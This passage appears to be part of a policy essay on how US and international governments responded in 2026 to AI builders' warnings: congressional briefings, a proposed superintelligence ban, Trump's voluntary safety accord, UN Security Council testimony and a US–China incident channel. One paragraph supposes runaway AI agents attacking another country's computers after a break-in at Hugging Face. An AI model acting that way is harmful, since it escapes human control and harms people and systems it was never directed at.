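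After Hinton's briefing, Sanders said he sensed growing urgency in Congress, and Lieu insisted that people must control AI and not the reverse, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. Both had already wanted tougher rules. Fourlis (2026), citing NBC, reports in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that only one Republican senator attended, so the briefing mostly reached people who already agreed with Hinton.

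CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until Congress had passed safeguards, but the House recessed anyway.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to TheWrap, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected that China would not stop just because the United States did. This objection to the bill applies whether or not Coxon and Hinton are right about the danger.

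### Trump, Vance and the Security Council

On 14 September, President Trump responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace by writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and claimed that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. It was unclear which powers he meant, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

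Vice President JD Vance said there were "obviously risks" in AI, but that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* took him to mean that large firms might want terms that favoured them over competitors. If so, he was accusing the companies of seeking regulatory capture. Trump objected mainly on strategic grounds and Vance mainly questioned the companies' motives, but neither said much about whether the builders were right.

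On 23 September Altman and Amodei appeared before the United Nations Security Council. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei called for common standards for testing models, an agreement not to use AI to make biological weapons, and international reporting of serious incidents. Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, said the technology leaders were telling governments not to rely on them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) also quotes his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, who compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and wanted international regulation.

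Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global governance. He had rejected global governance of AI in almost the same terms at the Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The American position had not changed despite the warnings made in between, including those from the heads of two leading American AI companies.

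Yoshua Bengio used his authority to challenge the executives. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he urged citizens and governments not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, which he said was the product of their own choices. Bengio and Amodei agree that the danger is serious. Unlike Teller and Oppenheimer, who disagreed about whether to build a weapon, Bengio and the companies disagree about how much the companies are to blame for the race.

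### The White House accord and the talks with China

Fifteen days after rejecting guardrails, Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from six companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos attended without signing. The accord asks each company for four things:

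- internal controls on what its models can do, including safeguards against unintended hacking;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the whole system.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to develop shared standards, which could later become law (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

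The accord overlaps with Amodei's earlier promise to admit outside evaluators, the one step he had said he would take alone. It does not include the limits on the pace of progress that he requested. It added little for Anthropic, but critics can now hold Google, Meta and xAI to a public promise. The builders' warnings probably made the White House want to be seen doing something about safety, and the accord let it do so while still opposing binding rules.

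Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But before Xi Jinping's visit that week, the United States and China had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. On 25 September the United States announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue with China, Axios reported.

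Amodei had asked for coordination with China on safety, but both governments had their own reasons to want a channel of communication. After the break-in at Hugging Face, either could imagine runaway agents from one country attacking computers in the other, and the victim mistaking the attack for an act of war. It is hard to say how much the builders' authority added to that fear.

In October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk with witnesses from the laboratories and employees who had recently left them, KSAT reported. A city has little power over how a company trains a model, but a public hearing lets outsiders challenge testimony they would not hear in a closed briefing.

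### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't distinguish voters who feared losing control of AI from those who objected to their electricity bills.

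Legislators have since taken up several of the builders' concerns. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, was rewriting a bill on frontier models to include audits of recursive self-improvement, and more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

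By early December, there was no consensus on which ideas could become law, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Sanders still relied on insider authority, telling the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say nobody can control. Senator Elizabeth Warren instead cited the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive as proof that technology billionaires cannot police themselves.

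Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a Trump veto. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* rates measures with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports, as most likely to pass. The export controls gained momentum from a scandal about Nvidia and China that was unrelated to warnings that AI might escape human control.

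### Who needed whom

The American government owned the atomic bomb and the records of how to make it. Because it decided who could see them, it could choose which scientists to consult and later shut out an adviser, as it did with Oppenheimer. But it needed the physicists' skill. In the autumn of 1945, many were returning to universities, and opponents of the May–Johnson bill could argue that good scientists would refuse to work under it. By 1950 this argument was much weaker, because Teller and Lawrence were eager to do what the General Advisory Committee had advised against.

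Truman could get the facts about the hydrogen bomb from people who worked for him. Private companies own AI models and hold the records, so Congress has had to ask them to describe their own failures. After the election, House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, the National Law Review reports. From January, the new majorities in Congress will be able to subpoena documents and testimony. They will still need to know what to ask for, and former employees could help with that even if their forecasts of extinction are wrong.

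The government has power over the companies because it buys their products, controls exports of the chips they use and can prosecute them. The Korea Times notes that the administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and that the Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk. Competition also limits what one company can achieve by refusing. When Anthropic rejected the military's terms, the government turned to OpenAI, much as officials in 1950 could turn to Teller.

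The heads of the laboratories can slow the work themselves, which no atomic scientist could do. Their employees are closer to the physicists of 1945, since the companies depend on skills that are hard to replace. If enough researchers refused to work on a dangerous model, their employer might have to stop. But that would stop only one company, so the employees who signed the July letter asked for government help in slowing every company at once.
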